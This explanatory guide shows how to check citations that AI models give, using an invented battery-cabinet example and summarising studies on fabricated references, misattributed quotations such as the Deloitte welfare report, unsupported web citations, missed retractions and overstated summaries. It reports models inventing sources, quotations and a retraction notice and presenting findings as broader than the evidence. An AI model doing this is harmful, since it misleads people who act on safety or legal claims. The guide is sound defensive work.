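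The researchers first searched for each title in a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of the references. A model then removed entries that weren't academic works and cleaned up badly extracted titles, leaving 1.54% unmatched. The researchers searched for those on Google Scholar and counted the ones they still couldn't match.

Some references had always failed such a search because of misprints or gaps in the catalogues. The share of unmatched references held steady until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues used that level as the ordinary error rate and attributed any excess to language models. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Extended to the end of the year, these figures give an estimated 146,932 fabricated references in the four collections in 2025.

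The method assumes that the ordinary error rate would have stayed flat without language models. If authors had started citing more works that catalogues hadn't yet indexed, the excess would include some of those real works. But fields where more of the writing shows signs of AI use had more unmatched references, and so did individual papers with such signs, which supports the researchers' reading. The estimate could also be too low, because it covers only made-up titles and because any title cited by several papers passed the Google Scholar step. The method can't show whether a particular reference is fabricated.

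Moderation and peer review stopped few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who don't audit reference lists. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that each of the 100 fabricated NeurIPS citations Ansari classified had got past three to five referees.

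Once a fabricated reference is in print, other papers can copy it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries on Google Scholar that exist only because some paper cites them. So a title in someone else's bibliography, or a search result marked as a citation without a linked document, isn't enough to show that the source exists. The checker needs the publisher's record or the document itself.

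### Why a famous author proves nothing

Someone in a hurry may look up the author instead of the paper, which answers the expertise question but doesn't establish that the paper exists. Zhao and colleagues found that this shortcut works badly. Authors named in fabricated references were 22.2% less likely than those in real ones to match any known researcher. When the name did belong to a real researcher, that person had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors named in comparable real references.

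Whatever the manager finds when he searches for D. Oravec, he still has to look for the paper. Models tend to attach made-up papers to well-published experts, so the paper may be fake even if Oravec is an engineer with a long list of papers on battery fires. If he finds nobody, Oravec may be made up or may be a real engineer who has published one paper.

### How fabricated references arise

A language model without search has no list of papers to consult. It writes a reference the way it writes any other text, one fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of what came before. If a reference appeared many times in the training data, the likely continuation is the true one. Otherwise the model produces a reference that only looks right.

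Niimi (2026), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested this account by asking GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of twenty topics in computer science. Of the 100 references, 15 were fully correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper. Accuracy rose with a paper's citation count (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the count). The model began to shift from guessing to recall at around 90 citations, and from about 1,250 it reproduced bibliographic records almost word for word. These thresholds come from one model and a small sample, so they will differ elsewhere.

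Titles and first authors became accurate at fairly low citation counts. Co-authors and journal names became accurate only at about 1,000 citations, and the accuracy of the year hardly depended on the count. Niimi suggests that the model bases the year on when the topic was popular. These differences are a good reason to search by title first and not to reject a work because the year doesn't match.

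Fame can also cause errors. Ian Goodfellow was the lead author of two heavily cited papers, "Generative adversarial nets" and "Generative adversarial networks". GPT-4.1 credited their authors with a nonexistent paper, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", whose title seems to blend those two titles with those of later surveys. Niimi compares this to a memory in which similar patterns merge, but as an analogy, not a demonstrated mechanism.

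Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine models write 108,000 references for *Where Fake Citations Are Made* and found that author names were wrong more often than titles, years or journals. That fits Niimi's results if most of the errors were in the names after the first. Chen and Quan's team then trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to predict which details would be wrong. A classifier trained on one detail, such as the title, did little better than chance on the others, so the model doesn't seem to have a single internal sign of fabrication.

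The researchers next identified small groups of neurons that were more active when a particular detail of a citation was wrong. Each group had between 30 and 224 neurons, out of about 1.8 million. Multiplying the activity of the title neurons by four cut the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 4.7%. Switching them off instead raised the share to 82.8%, while switching off random neurons lowered it to 59.9%. The harm from amplifying the neurons is the stronger evidence that they contribute to fabrication, because the benefit of switching them off was smaller and inconsistent. For journal names, switching off the relevant neurons reduced accuracy. The experiment covered one model and ten computer science topics, and nobody could yet use the method to check a reference in a commercial model's answer.

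Neither account fully explains why models with search invent web addresses. One guess in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* is that a model blends the patterns of pages it has retrieved into a plausible-looking address, but the researchers couldn't test this because they couldn't see inside the commercial systems.

### Documents that databases omit

The studies above mostly concern academic papers, which catalogues cover well. Safety claims often rely on other documents, such as standards, manufacturers' bulletins, fire-service guidance, product recalls and laboratory reports. A scholarly search will miss many of these even when they are genuine.

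Suppose models cite 100 safety documents, of which 90 are real and 10 are fabricated, and a scholarly catalogue lists only 30 of the real ones. A search of the catalogue will fail for 60 real documents and all 10 fabricated ones. A checker who reported all 70 as fabricated would be wrong six times out of seven.

Automatic tools have this problem even with academic references. Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five of them in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* and found them useful as early warnings but limited by gaps in the databases, incomplete records and mistakes in extracting references. The machine-learning conference ICLR automatically checked its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed fabrications, but *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for such tools, notes that the organisers reported a significant rate of false alarms. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) reports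 that several commercial checkers return only "real" or "fake" without identifying the faulty detail, so a genuine standard cited with the wrong year could get the same verdict as an invented one.

*PseudoBench* (2026), a benchmark on AI agents that produce pseudoscience, has a more careful rule. The checking model must not call a reference hallucinated just because it is incomplete, must leave it unflagged when the evidence is inconclusive, and must state where it searched. The rule suits counting fabrications, since false accusations would inflate the total. It's too lenient for someone about to act on the claim, because a source nobody can find would go unflagged.

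A safety check needs three possible results: found, fabricated and not found. It should report "fabricated" only if the document is missing from a place where it would have to appear if it were real. For a journal article, that place is the table of contents of the cited issue, which may list another article on the pages given. For a standard, it is the issuing body's catalogue, including withdrawn editions. Many standards cost money, but the catalogue entry is enough to show that the standard exists.

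For the fourth sentence of the cabinet answer, the checker should look for the Calder Fire Institute, then for the guideline in its list of publications, and then for the quoted words. If the list is incomplete, an email to the institute may confirm whether the guideline exists. If it doesn't, the checker should record "not found", the places searched and the date. The manager then can't use the guideline to justify leaving out the fan, but the checker shouldn't tell him that the assistant made the guideline up.

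## Does the source say what the model reports?

Once a source is found, someone has to read it and compare it with the model's claim. Suppose the building manager now has D. Oravec's paper, which the assistant cited for its claim that gas from a failed cell escapes through door gaps before it can ignite.

### Comparing the claim with the text

1. Open the document itself, in the edition that the answer cites. Abstracts, press releases and search previews often leave out conditions. If only the abstract is available, write that down.
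2. Find the passage. Search for a number or an unusual word from the claim, then for synonyms, and look through tables, captions and footnotes. Copy the passage and its page number into the column for E's own words.
3. Compare the wording. "May reduce" is weaker than "reduces", and "did not explode" is weaker than "cannot explode".
4. Compare the numbers, including their units and what any percentage is a percentage of.
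5. Compare the scope. The source may cover one product, one group of patients or one kind of room, while the claim covers them all.
6. Read the text around the passage for qualifications. They may be in the paragraph before it, in a note under a table or in a section on limitations.

In this invented paper, the passage reads: "With a 20 mm gap under the door, gas from one failed cell stayed too dilute to ignite. When a second cell failed, it reached the ignition limit within six minutes." The assistant's claim clearly comes from this result, but it leaves out the second cell and the size of the gap. The second cell matters because a failing cell can heat its neighbours until they fail too. If the manager's door has a draught strip, the paper doesn't support doing without a fan, and it gives him some reason to install one.

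The narrower questions that Godden and Walton list under the opinion question help with the harder cases. If the answer quotes E, the checker looks for the exact words. An exact quotation can still mislead if the assistant cut it short. For example, the guideline's sentence about installing cabinets without mechanical ventilation might continue "in rooms with a permanent opening to the outside".

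If the answer paraphrases E, the checker asks what E asserted and how the claim follows from it. Oravec's result implies the assistant's claim only if ordinary doors have a 20 mm gap, which the paper doesn't establish. The missing premise might come from another expert, such as a door manufacturer. In that case, Godden and Walton ask whether there is evidence that the two experts disagree.

E's own statement may also be unclear. A "ventilated room" could mean one with a fan or one with only a window. Godden and Walton ask whether the model's interpretation was justified and whether others are plausible. When safety depends on the answer, the checker should record each plausible reading and follow the most cautious one until the author clarifies.

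### Four kinds of mismatch

Sometimes the source contains the claim and only a detail of the reference, such as the page number, is wrong. The checker then corrects the detail and doesn't record the claim as misattributed. Details that identify a version matter more, because the 2016 edition of a standard may permit something that the 2023 edition forbids.

A cited work may also be real but not contain the claim. In *OpenBioRQ*, a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, Jeong (2026) describes a model that reported that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective. The identifier it gave led to a real ophthalmology study with no mention of a vaccine. The figure was roughly right, and the model had named the right trial in its text. Before dropping such a claim, the checker should look for the paper the identifier probably should have led to, and then start the checks again with that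 paper.

When a model leaves out the conditions on a claim, as with Oravec's result, the checker can compare each condition in the source with the reader's situation. If they all hold, the source supports acting on the claim in this case, even though the model overstated it. If one fails, or nobody knows whether it holds, the source doesn't support the action.

Finally, the source may only be repeating someone else's claim. One of the three test reports might state that, according to the manufacturer, the cabinet had already survived an earlier fire test. The laboratory didn't run that test, so it can't vouch for the result. The checker should enter the manufacturer as E and look for the original test report, starting again with the existence check. Some papers describe a claim only to reject it, and a keyword search will find those descriptions too.

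### The quotation in the Deloitte report

In July 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a report on the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that can suspend people's welfare payments. The report cost taxpayers A$439,000, according to an *Australian Financial Review* story stored in the AI Incident Database. Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, found that it cited at least half a dozen academic works that did not exist. He then found a problem with a real source it cited.

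The report cited *Deanna Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on "robo-debt", the government's unlawful automated system for claiming back welfare payments. It credited "Justice Davis" with a statement at paragraphs 25 and 26. According to the statement, officials must be satisfied on the evidence that a debt is owed, and a person's entitlements "cannot lawfully be reduced based on an assumption unsupported by evidence".

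The judge's name is Jennifer Davies. On 27 August 2025, the employment department (DEWR) forwarded a journalist's query to Deloitte in an email it has since published. The journalist pointed out that the quotation does not appear in Davies's consent orders, which are court orders that both sides agreed to. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of a press report, adds that paragraphs 25 and 26 do not exist.

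The case would have passed an existence check, since both the case and the judge are real. The misspelled name is a wrong detail about a real work, while the quotation is a claim the work does not contain. A checker only had to open the orders and look for paragraph 25 to discover this. The quoted sentence might even be a fair statement of the law, but the court did not make that statement in this case. Some press coverage confused the two faults. Another report in the AI Incident Database calls the case itself fabricated, and a reader who believed that would reject a genuine precedent.

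According to Newsday, Rudge told reporters that he considered the misquotation more serious than the invented academic works because the document was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law. Deloitte deleted the quotation from a revised version that autumn and apologised to the head of the department in a letter of 14 October (Deloitte, 2025). The firm maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations (Fortune, 2025).

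A language model probably wrote the quotation, but this isn't certain. Deloitte disclosed in the revised version that it had used GPT-4o, but the passage quoted in *Deloitte will refund Australian government for AI hallucination-filled report* is about comparing the system's computer code with its requirements and doesn't mention legal research. The content check is the same whether a person or a language model made the mistake.

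### Working links and unsupported claims

Onweller and colleagues measured how often models' citations pass each stage of such a check. They gave 14 models web search and had them write reports with citations to answer research queries from a set of 130. A program then opened each cited page, and a judging model compared the page with the sentence that cited it.

Each citation received three scores, each 0 or 1. The link score was 1 if the page loaded, and the relevance score was 1 if the page covered the same topic as the sentence citing it. The factual score was 1 if the page supported the facts in the sentence or was consistent with them. The factual score was 0 if the page contradicted the facts, didn't contain them or left the judge uncertain.

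Links worked more than 94% of the time for 12 of the 14 models. For each of the eleven frontier models (those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), more than 80% of the cited pages were relevant. But the share of citations whose pages supported the claims ranged from only 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4's links practically always worked and 93.7% of its pages were relevant, yet only 47.7% of its citations led to a page that supported the claim. A working link to a page on the right subject is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

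The factual scores have several weaknesses:

- Because "uncertain" counts as 0, a failed citation is one that the judge could not confirm, and not necessarily one that the page contradicts.
- The parser's habit of pairing citations with earlier uncited sentences may cause some of the failures.
- The relevance judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, which is less than a thousand words. Onweller and colleagues don't say whether the factual judge had the same limit. If it did, it would have missed any support further down a long page.
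- People reviewed 50–100 of the judge's decisions to calibrate it, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with it.

Most of these weaknesses would make the models look worse than they are. Accepting a page that is merely "consistent" with a claim would make them look better, since a page can be consistent with a claim without establishing it.

### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much research two of the models could do by setting the maximum number of tool calls, such as web searches, at seven levels between 2 and 150. The table gives the share of citations that passed the factual test.

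| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 79% to 17%, a drop of 62 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%, a drop of 22 points. The paper summarizes this as a drop of "approximately 42% on average", which is the mean of the two drops and is therefore in percentage points. Relative to their starting scores, GPT-5.4 lost 79% and Opus 4.6 lost 28%, so the average describes neither model well.

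The individual figures are shaky, partly because each may rest on only a few dozen citations. The paper doesn't report how many citations each setting produced, but with ten tool calls, Opus 4.6 scored 92.3% for relevance and 74.4% for facts, which would match 36 and 29 citations out of 39. The results also don't fit the main test very well. There, the frontier models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, and GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, higher than at any setting above 2 calls in the table. Still, the almost steady decline in both models is harder to dismiss than any one figure.

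Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout, so the models kept finding suitable pages. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model that has to combine many pages attaches facts to the wrong ones. Another possible explanation is that longer research leads to more detailed claims, which are harder for a single page to support.

### Real papers, wrong claims

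Jeong ran the existence check and the content check separately. GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 answered unsettled biomedical research questions using ten search tools for medical and scientific databases. Only about 35 (0.7%) of their 4,863 citations led to no record. Jeong initially treated temporary refusals by the databases as missing records, which made the first count of fabrications more than ten times too high.

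For the content check, a judging model used the title and abstract of each cited record to classify the record as supporting the claim, partially supporting it or not supporting it. Jeong calls citations in the last group "wrong-paper" citations. These made up 15.9% of the citations to real records when GLM-5.1 was the judge and 10.6% when Claude Opus 4.7 was.

DeepSeek-V4 supplied 72% of these citations, so the overall rates mostly reflect its performance. The models differed widely:

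| Model that gave the citations | Citations to real records | Wrong-paper rate, GLM-5.1 as judge | Wrong-paper rate, Opus 4.7 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 56.7% | 64.9% |

GLM-5.1 was stricter than Opus 4.7 with the other two models' citations but more lenient with its own. That may be favouritism, but GLM-5.1 produced so few citations that it may also be chance.

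A reader without medical expertise also labelled 50 of the citations without seeing the judges' verdicts. Jeong had weighted this sample towards citations the judges had rejected or disagreed about. The reader rejected 6 citations, 5 of which both judges had also rejected. GLM-5.1 rejected 18 of the 50 and Opus 4.7 rejected 11. The judges may reject borderline citations too readily, or the reader may have accepted papers because they were on the right topic. Only medical experts could settle that, and Jeong has not yet had them check the sample.

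Reading only abstracts seems to have had little effect on the overall wrong-paper rate. When a judge read the full text for 149 citations, the rate was 16.1%. But an abstract often leaves out the conditions a finding depends on, so the checker needs to read the whole paper for a safety-relevant claim.

Some answers met the benchmark's standard for citing real evidence despite containing a wrong-paper citation. Of these, 73% also had a citation that supported its claim. A single citation is therefore not enough to accept or reject a whole answer.

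Jeong found a much higher rate of misattribution in the benchmark's model-written reference answers. Almost all of their citations led to real papers, but about 74% of those papers did not support the claims. A second judge reached nearly the same figure on a sample. A model-written answer key could therefore contain the same errors it is used to detect.

### Medical answers and why the estimates differ

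*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests models' answers to common medical questions using SourceCheckup, a system that splits each answer into statements and has a model compare them with the sources provided. Across seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources, between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half the answers were not fully supported.

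Doctors checked the judging model's work. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that in an earlier version of the study, the model agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. This is better evidence that the judge is reliable than Onweller and colleagues or Jeong provide for their judges. But GPT-4o is now an old model, so the rates may not apply to current models.

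The failure rate is 30% for statements but nearly half for answers, because an answer fails if any of its statements fails. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, an answer with *n* statements would be fully supported with probability 0.7ⁿ. For five statements that is 17%, so 83% of such answers would fail. Fewer than half of GPT-4o's answers failed, so either the answers were very short or, more likely, unsupported statements tended to occur together in the same answers.

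The three studies also differ in what the judge read and what counted as a failure:

| Study | What it counts | What the judge read | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | Sentence with one citation | Cited web page | Facts contradicted, absent or uncertain | 23–61% for frontier models |
| Jeong | Citation to a real record | Title and abstract | No support, while partial support passes | 15.9% or 10.6%, depending on the judge |
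| Wu and colleagues | Statement | Sources given with the answer | No support | About 30% for GPT-4o with web search |
| Wu and colleagues | Whole answer | Sources given with the answer | Any statement without support | 50–90% across seven models |

Jeong's rates may be lower than the others largely because partial support did not count as failure. GLM-5.1 rated 46.7% of the citations as partial support, and Opus 4.7 rated 28.1% that way. If these had counted as failures, the rates would have been 62.6% and 38.7%, close to the range that Onweller and colleagues found. The models, subjects and search tools also differed, so the exact contribution of each factor is unknown.

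A safety check should use the stricter standard. In Jeong's audit, partial support includes papers about the wrong population, and it could easily include claims stripped of their conditions. When a judge reconsidered 25 partial citations with only yes or no as answers, it rejected 10. A checker who finds partial support should write down which part of the claim the source covers and treat the rest as uncited. In the cabinet example, Oravec's paper covers one failed cell behind a door with a 20 mm gap, so the manager still has no source for his own door or for a fire that spreads to a second cell.

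## Is the source qualified, and what is its statement based on?

A source can exist, contain the claim it is cited for and still deserve little weight. Walton's questions about expertise, field, trustworthiness and backup evidence test for this. How to check the first three depends on whether the source is a person, an institution or a study.

### People and institutions

If the source is a person, the checker should first confirm who they are, since many experts share a name. The employer printed on D. Oravec's paper helps identify the right Oravec. Public registers show whether a doctor or engineer holds a current licence, and some also give the speciality. A publication list shows what someone has worked on and how recently, which a title such as "Professor" does not.

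The next step is to write the claim as narrowly as possible and ask who would normally investigate it. Suppose the building manager asks whether leaking gas could harm an employee who walks into the storeroom. The assistant answers that the gas is harmless once it has spread through the room, and cites Oravec. Oravec is an expert on how battery gas spreads, but the paper reports only that gas from one failed cell stayed too dilute to ignite. A toxicologist would study whether people can safely breathe it, and carbon monoxide can poison someone at a small fraction of the concentration at which it burns. This mistake is harder to notice than citing a family doctor on nuclear fusion, because both questions are about the same gas in the same room.

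The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Evaluating Claims to Expertise* adds the question of whether the field has any experts at all, which Walton's six questions leave implicit. If a battery chemistry has been on sale for two years, nobody, however qualified, has seen how it behaves after fifteen.

To judge trustworthiness, the checker looks at the paper's disclosure statement, the expert's employer and any patents or consulting work. A statement deserves less weight if it serves the expert's own interests, but may deserve extra weight if it goes against them. For example, if the cabinet's manufacturer warns that the gas can explode in a closed room, the manager has good reason to believe the warning.

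The first check on an institution is whether the question falls within its remit. A fire institute may be qualified to advise on ventilation but not on a building's wiring. The second check is whether the document is an official position. Institutions also publish consultation drafts, staff working papers and reports by outside contractors, often with a note that the views are the authors' own. That note is usually on the first or last page, and a model's answer can easily omit it. If the Calder Fire Institute sends the manager a guideline marked "draft for comment", the document is real and comes from a competent body, but the institute hasn't yet committed itself to it.

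### Studies and retractions

When the source is a study, the checker records its type (a trial, a survey of records, a laboratory test, a computer simulation, a review), who paid for it and whether the journal has retracted it. If the study had outside funding, the checker also asks whether the researchers were free to publish a result unfavorable to the funder. A laboratory that tests cabinets for their manufacturer, for example, may not have that freedom. Outside funding alone is not a reason to discard a study.

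A retraction means that the journal has withdrawn the article. The checker should open the article's current page on the publisher's site, since a saved copy may predate the retraction notice, and search the Retraction Watch database for the title. The checker should also read any notice for the reason, because a journal may retract an article whose data are unreliable or one that the authors had already published elsewhere, and only the first reason undermines the finding.

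Asking a model instead works badly. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of public attention. All the retractions were at least nine months older than the models' training data. GPT-OSS 120B recognised 18% of them, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. All three missed the same 125 articles, so comparing their answers would not have exposed those retractions. In many of the wrong answers, the reason given was that the abstract didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that the models were only checking the text they were given.

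When they had only the title and abstract, the models wrongly reported a retraction only 28 times across 34,070 articles. A checker should therefore look into any retraction reported by a model without search, but can conclude almost nothing from an answer of "not retracted". The stated reasons are unreliable either way. One model invented a retraction notice, with a journal, a volume number and a charge of plagiarism, for an article that had not been retracted.

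Web search helps, but not enough. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) put five questions about each of 15 retracted articles to the free versions of nine AI tools in mid-2025. Two questions asked for an overview of the topic and its main articles, one for a summary of the retracted article, and two about the retraction itself. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for 8 of the 15 articles. Three tools sold for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) didn't answer all five correctly for any article. SciSpace also included 8 of the 15 articles in its overviews without a warning, compared with 2 for Microsoft Copilot. Copilot's low figure doesn't prove that it recognised the retractions, because a tool that never found an article would also avoid this error.

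The same problem affects *AI misuse of retracted literature*, which asked three models 93 questions about stem cells, each drawn from a retracted article. ChatGPT based 74 answers on retracted articles, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek based only one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the article behind the question, so DeepSeek may have avoided the retracted work only because it failed to find it.

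### What the statement rests on

The backup evidence question is about what evidence the expert relied on. Answering it fully takes training, but much of the work is comparing the study with the situation in which someone will use the result.

The right study design depends on the claim. A randomised trial is usually the best evidence that a drug works, but a trial with a few hundred patients will probably miss a side effect that affects one in 5,000. Records from many thousands of users are more informative for that. For the battery cabinet, a full-size test that makes cells fail is better evidence than a simulation. The test conditions matter as much as the design, since a half-charged battery in a large, cold hall may behave differently from a full one in a warm storeroom.

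The checker should also look at the size of an effect and the range of values compatible with the data. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints the abstract of a breast cancer trial that calls treatment A "as effective as" treatment B. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast the cancer progressed in the two groups, was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14. The data are compatible with progression from 26% slower to 14% faster on treatment A. The trial failed to find a difference between the treatments, but if doctors would accept at most a 10% faster rate, it hasn't shown that A is good enough.

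"No harm was found" needs the same care, because a test may have had little chance of finding any. The assistant cites three laboratories whose cabinets passed fire tests without exploding. Suppose that each laboratory tested one cabinet and that every cabinet has the same probability *p* of exploding in such a test. The chance of seeing no explosion in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest value of *p* that the results do not rule out at the usual 95% level:

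(1 − *p*)³ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

So cabinets that explode more than half the time could still pass three tests. For large *n* the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 1% would take about 300 tests without an explosion. Engineers have other reasons to trust a design, such as knowing how its vents work, but those reasons need checking too.

More tests don't help if the setup can't produce the harm. If the laboratories burned their cabinets in an open hall, the gas had nowhere to collect, and even a dangerous cabinet would have passed. A good test report shows that the setup could have revealed the danger, for instance by including a cabinet known to explode under those conditions.

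Sound evidence may also not be enough to establish the safety claim, which here is that the manager can leave out the fan. The checker can find the gap by writing down what else would have to be true for the claim to follow.

| Evidence | What it shows | What the claim also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of healthy cells | Cells in good condition release almost no gas | No cell in the cabinet will ever fail |
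| Oravec's paper | Gas from one failed cell stayed too dilute to ignite with a 20 mm gap under the door | The storeroom door has such a gap, and the failure won't spread |
| Three fire tests in an open hall | Three cabinets did not explode there | A closed storeroom gives the same result, and so do other cabinets |

The first row is the most misleading. The finding about healthy cells may be correct, but the fan is there in case a cell fails.

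### Which sources models choose

A model with web search depends on what its search engine returns. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Reddit and YouTube dominated ChatGPT's and Grok's search results and ranked high in DeepSeek's, but neither appeared in Claude's. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping site, was prominent only in DeepSeek's results.

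The top ten domains supplied 21.3% of ChatGPT's results and 32.3% of Grok's. People may ask the two systems about different things, so the researchers also sent the same 1,000 prompts to all four companies' models through their programming interfaces. In that test, the top ten domains supplied 47.8% of the results for OpenAI's model and 29% for Grok. Answers to the same question can therefore rest on quite different sources depending on the assistant.

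The models tended to cite pages on higher-ranked sites, which Amani and colleagues describe as more authoritative. Their ranking, Tranco, measures popularity, so a high rank doesn't establish expertise. A large discussion forum can rank far above a fire laboratory. ChatGPT also searched the web less often for health questions than for travel questions. Its health answers therefore relied more often on the model's memory, where retractions are most likely to go unnoticed. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), for example, OLMo-3-7B confidently repeated a finding without taking account of its later correction or retraction.

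When two sources disagree, models favour certain kinds. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that differed in one detail about a made-up person, building or event, and asked which detail was right. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how far the answer moved:

preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without)

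P(A) is the probability the model gives the first table's version. The facts and sources were fictional, so the models couldn't have learned about them in training. Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also tended to prefer newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Academic titles had only a weak effect.

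An official source is often a sensible default, but this ranking ignores the source's field of expertise. A model that follows it could prefer a city's general web page to a specialist's measurements. Repeating a claim from a weak source could also reverse the ranking. The models in this experiment are fairly old, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Whether models recognise strong evidence

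In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested models on biological hypotheses with known answers, such as whether a drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in a cancer cell line. For each hypothesis, they gave a model up to 16 results from related experiments, but not the result that settled the question, and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true.

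The researchers graded the answers by Brier score, the average of (*p* − θ)², where *p* is the stated probability and θ is 1 for a supported hypothesis and 0 for an unsupported one. Lower scores are better. Half the hypotheses were supported, and a forecaster who always answered 50% would score 0.25. Neither Claude Opus 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly better than that.

Both models were better at ranking the hypotheses. Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, Opus 5 would rate the supported one higher about 75% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. Their main problem was assigning probabilities that were too low. The low probabilities may have been partly reasonable, since a scientist might expect most such hypotheses to fail. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their probabilities slightly but made their rankings worse.

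The models also reacted too strongly to single results. Igoe and colleagues compared how far the models' confidence in hypotheses moved after each result with how often the hypotheses proved correct. They summarised the comparison as a slope, β, which is 1 if the changes in confidence are the right size. Every model scored below 1. Suppose a model with a β of 0.5 moves from 50% to 80% after reading one experiment, which multiplies the odds by four. The odds should only have doubled, which would have put the model at 67%. In the drug experiments, Opus 5 also gave more weight to broad summaries than to specific measurements, although experts had ranked the measurements as more relevant. The equivalent mistake in a safety check would be to trust a general statement about batteries over a test of this cabinet.

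These results come from short, standardised summaries of biological data, and models may do better or worse with whole papers. Training can also reduce the weakness, as a smaller model trained on the task reached a Brier score of 0.177.

Models seem to judge the direction of a finding better than its size. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 repeated the analyses behind published studies. They reached the original conclusion in 80–83% of cases, but their average effect was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one in only 24–34%. Either the models or the original researchers could be responsible for a mismatch. Agreement on direction alone is not much use for a dose or a load limit.

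Wording can also sway a model's judgment. Yun and colleagues took 30 abstracts of cancer trials that had found no significant benefit but presented the result favourably, a practice known as spin. They compared these with versions that other researchers had rewritten to remove the spin. Spin raised human experts' ratings of a treatment's benefit by 0.71 points on a ten-point scale, and raised the ratings of all 22 models by more. When asked whether an abstract contained spin, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time, yet spin still influenced its ratings more than the experts'. A checker who uses a model to read a study should therefore ask it directly whether the abstract claims more than the results support, and Yun and colleagues found that prompts could reduce the effect of spin.

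### Overstated summaries

A model's summary may make even a good study sound broader than it is. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They checked whether a result about the participants had become a statement about people in general, the past tense had become the present, or a finding had become a recommendation.

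A trial in young people with type 2 diabetes found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Llama 3.3 70B summarised it as showing that dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option", but the conclusion it was summarising covered blood sugar and body mass index and didn't describe the drug as safe. In another case, a study found that drinking coffee "did not result in" significantly more early heartbeats, and ChatGPT wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. By changing the tense, ChatGPT presented a failure to find harm in one group as a general assurance.

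Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to include a broad conclusion in their summaries. The table gives the share of summaries of 100 medical abstracts that contained one. Only 20% of the abstracts themselves did.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

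Across the study, the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. All these models are now old. Peters and Chin-Yee compared only the scope of the wording, so their counts don't show how many of the broader statements were false. A change to the present tense is often harmless, but it matters when the reader's situation differs from the study's, as it does for a patient in the second year on a drug that researchers studied for 26 weeks.

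Sometimes the exaggeration is in the source itself. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a method for detecting it, compares the claims in a paper's abstract and introduction with the evidence in the same paper. It classifies a claim as overstated if the evidence doesn't justify it, and as partially overstated if the evidence supports only parts of the claim. A person can make the same comparison for one claim by reading the results and limitations before returning to the abstract.

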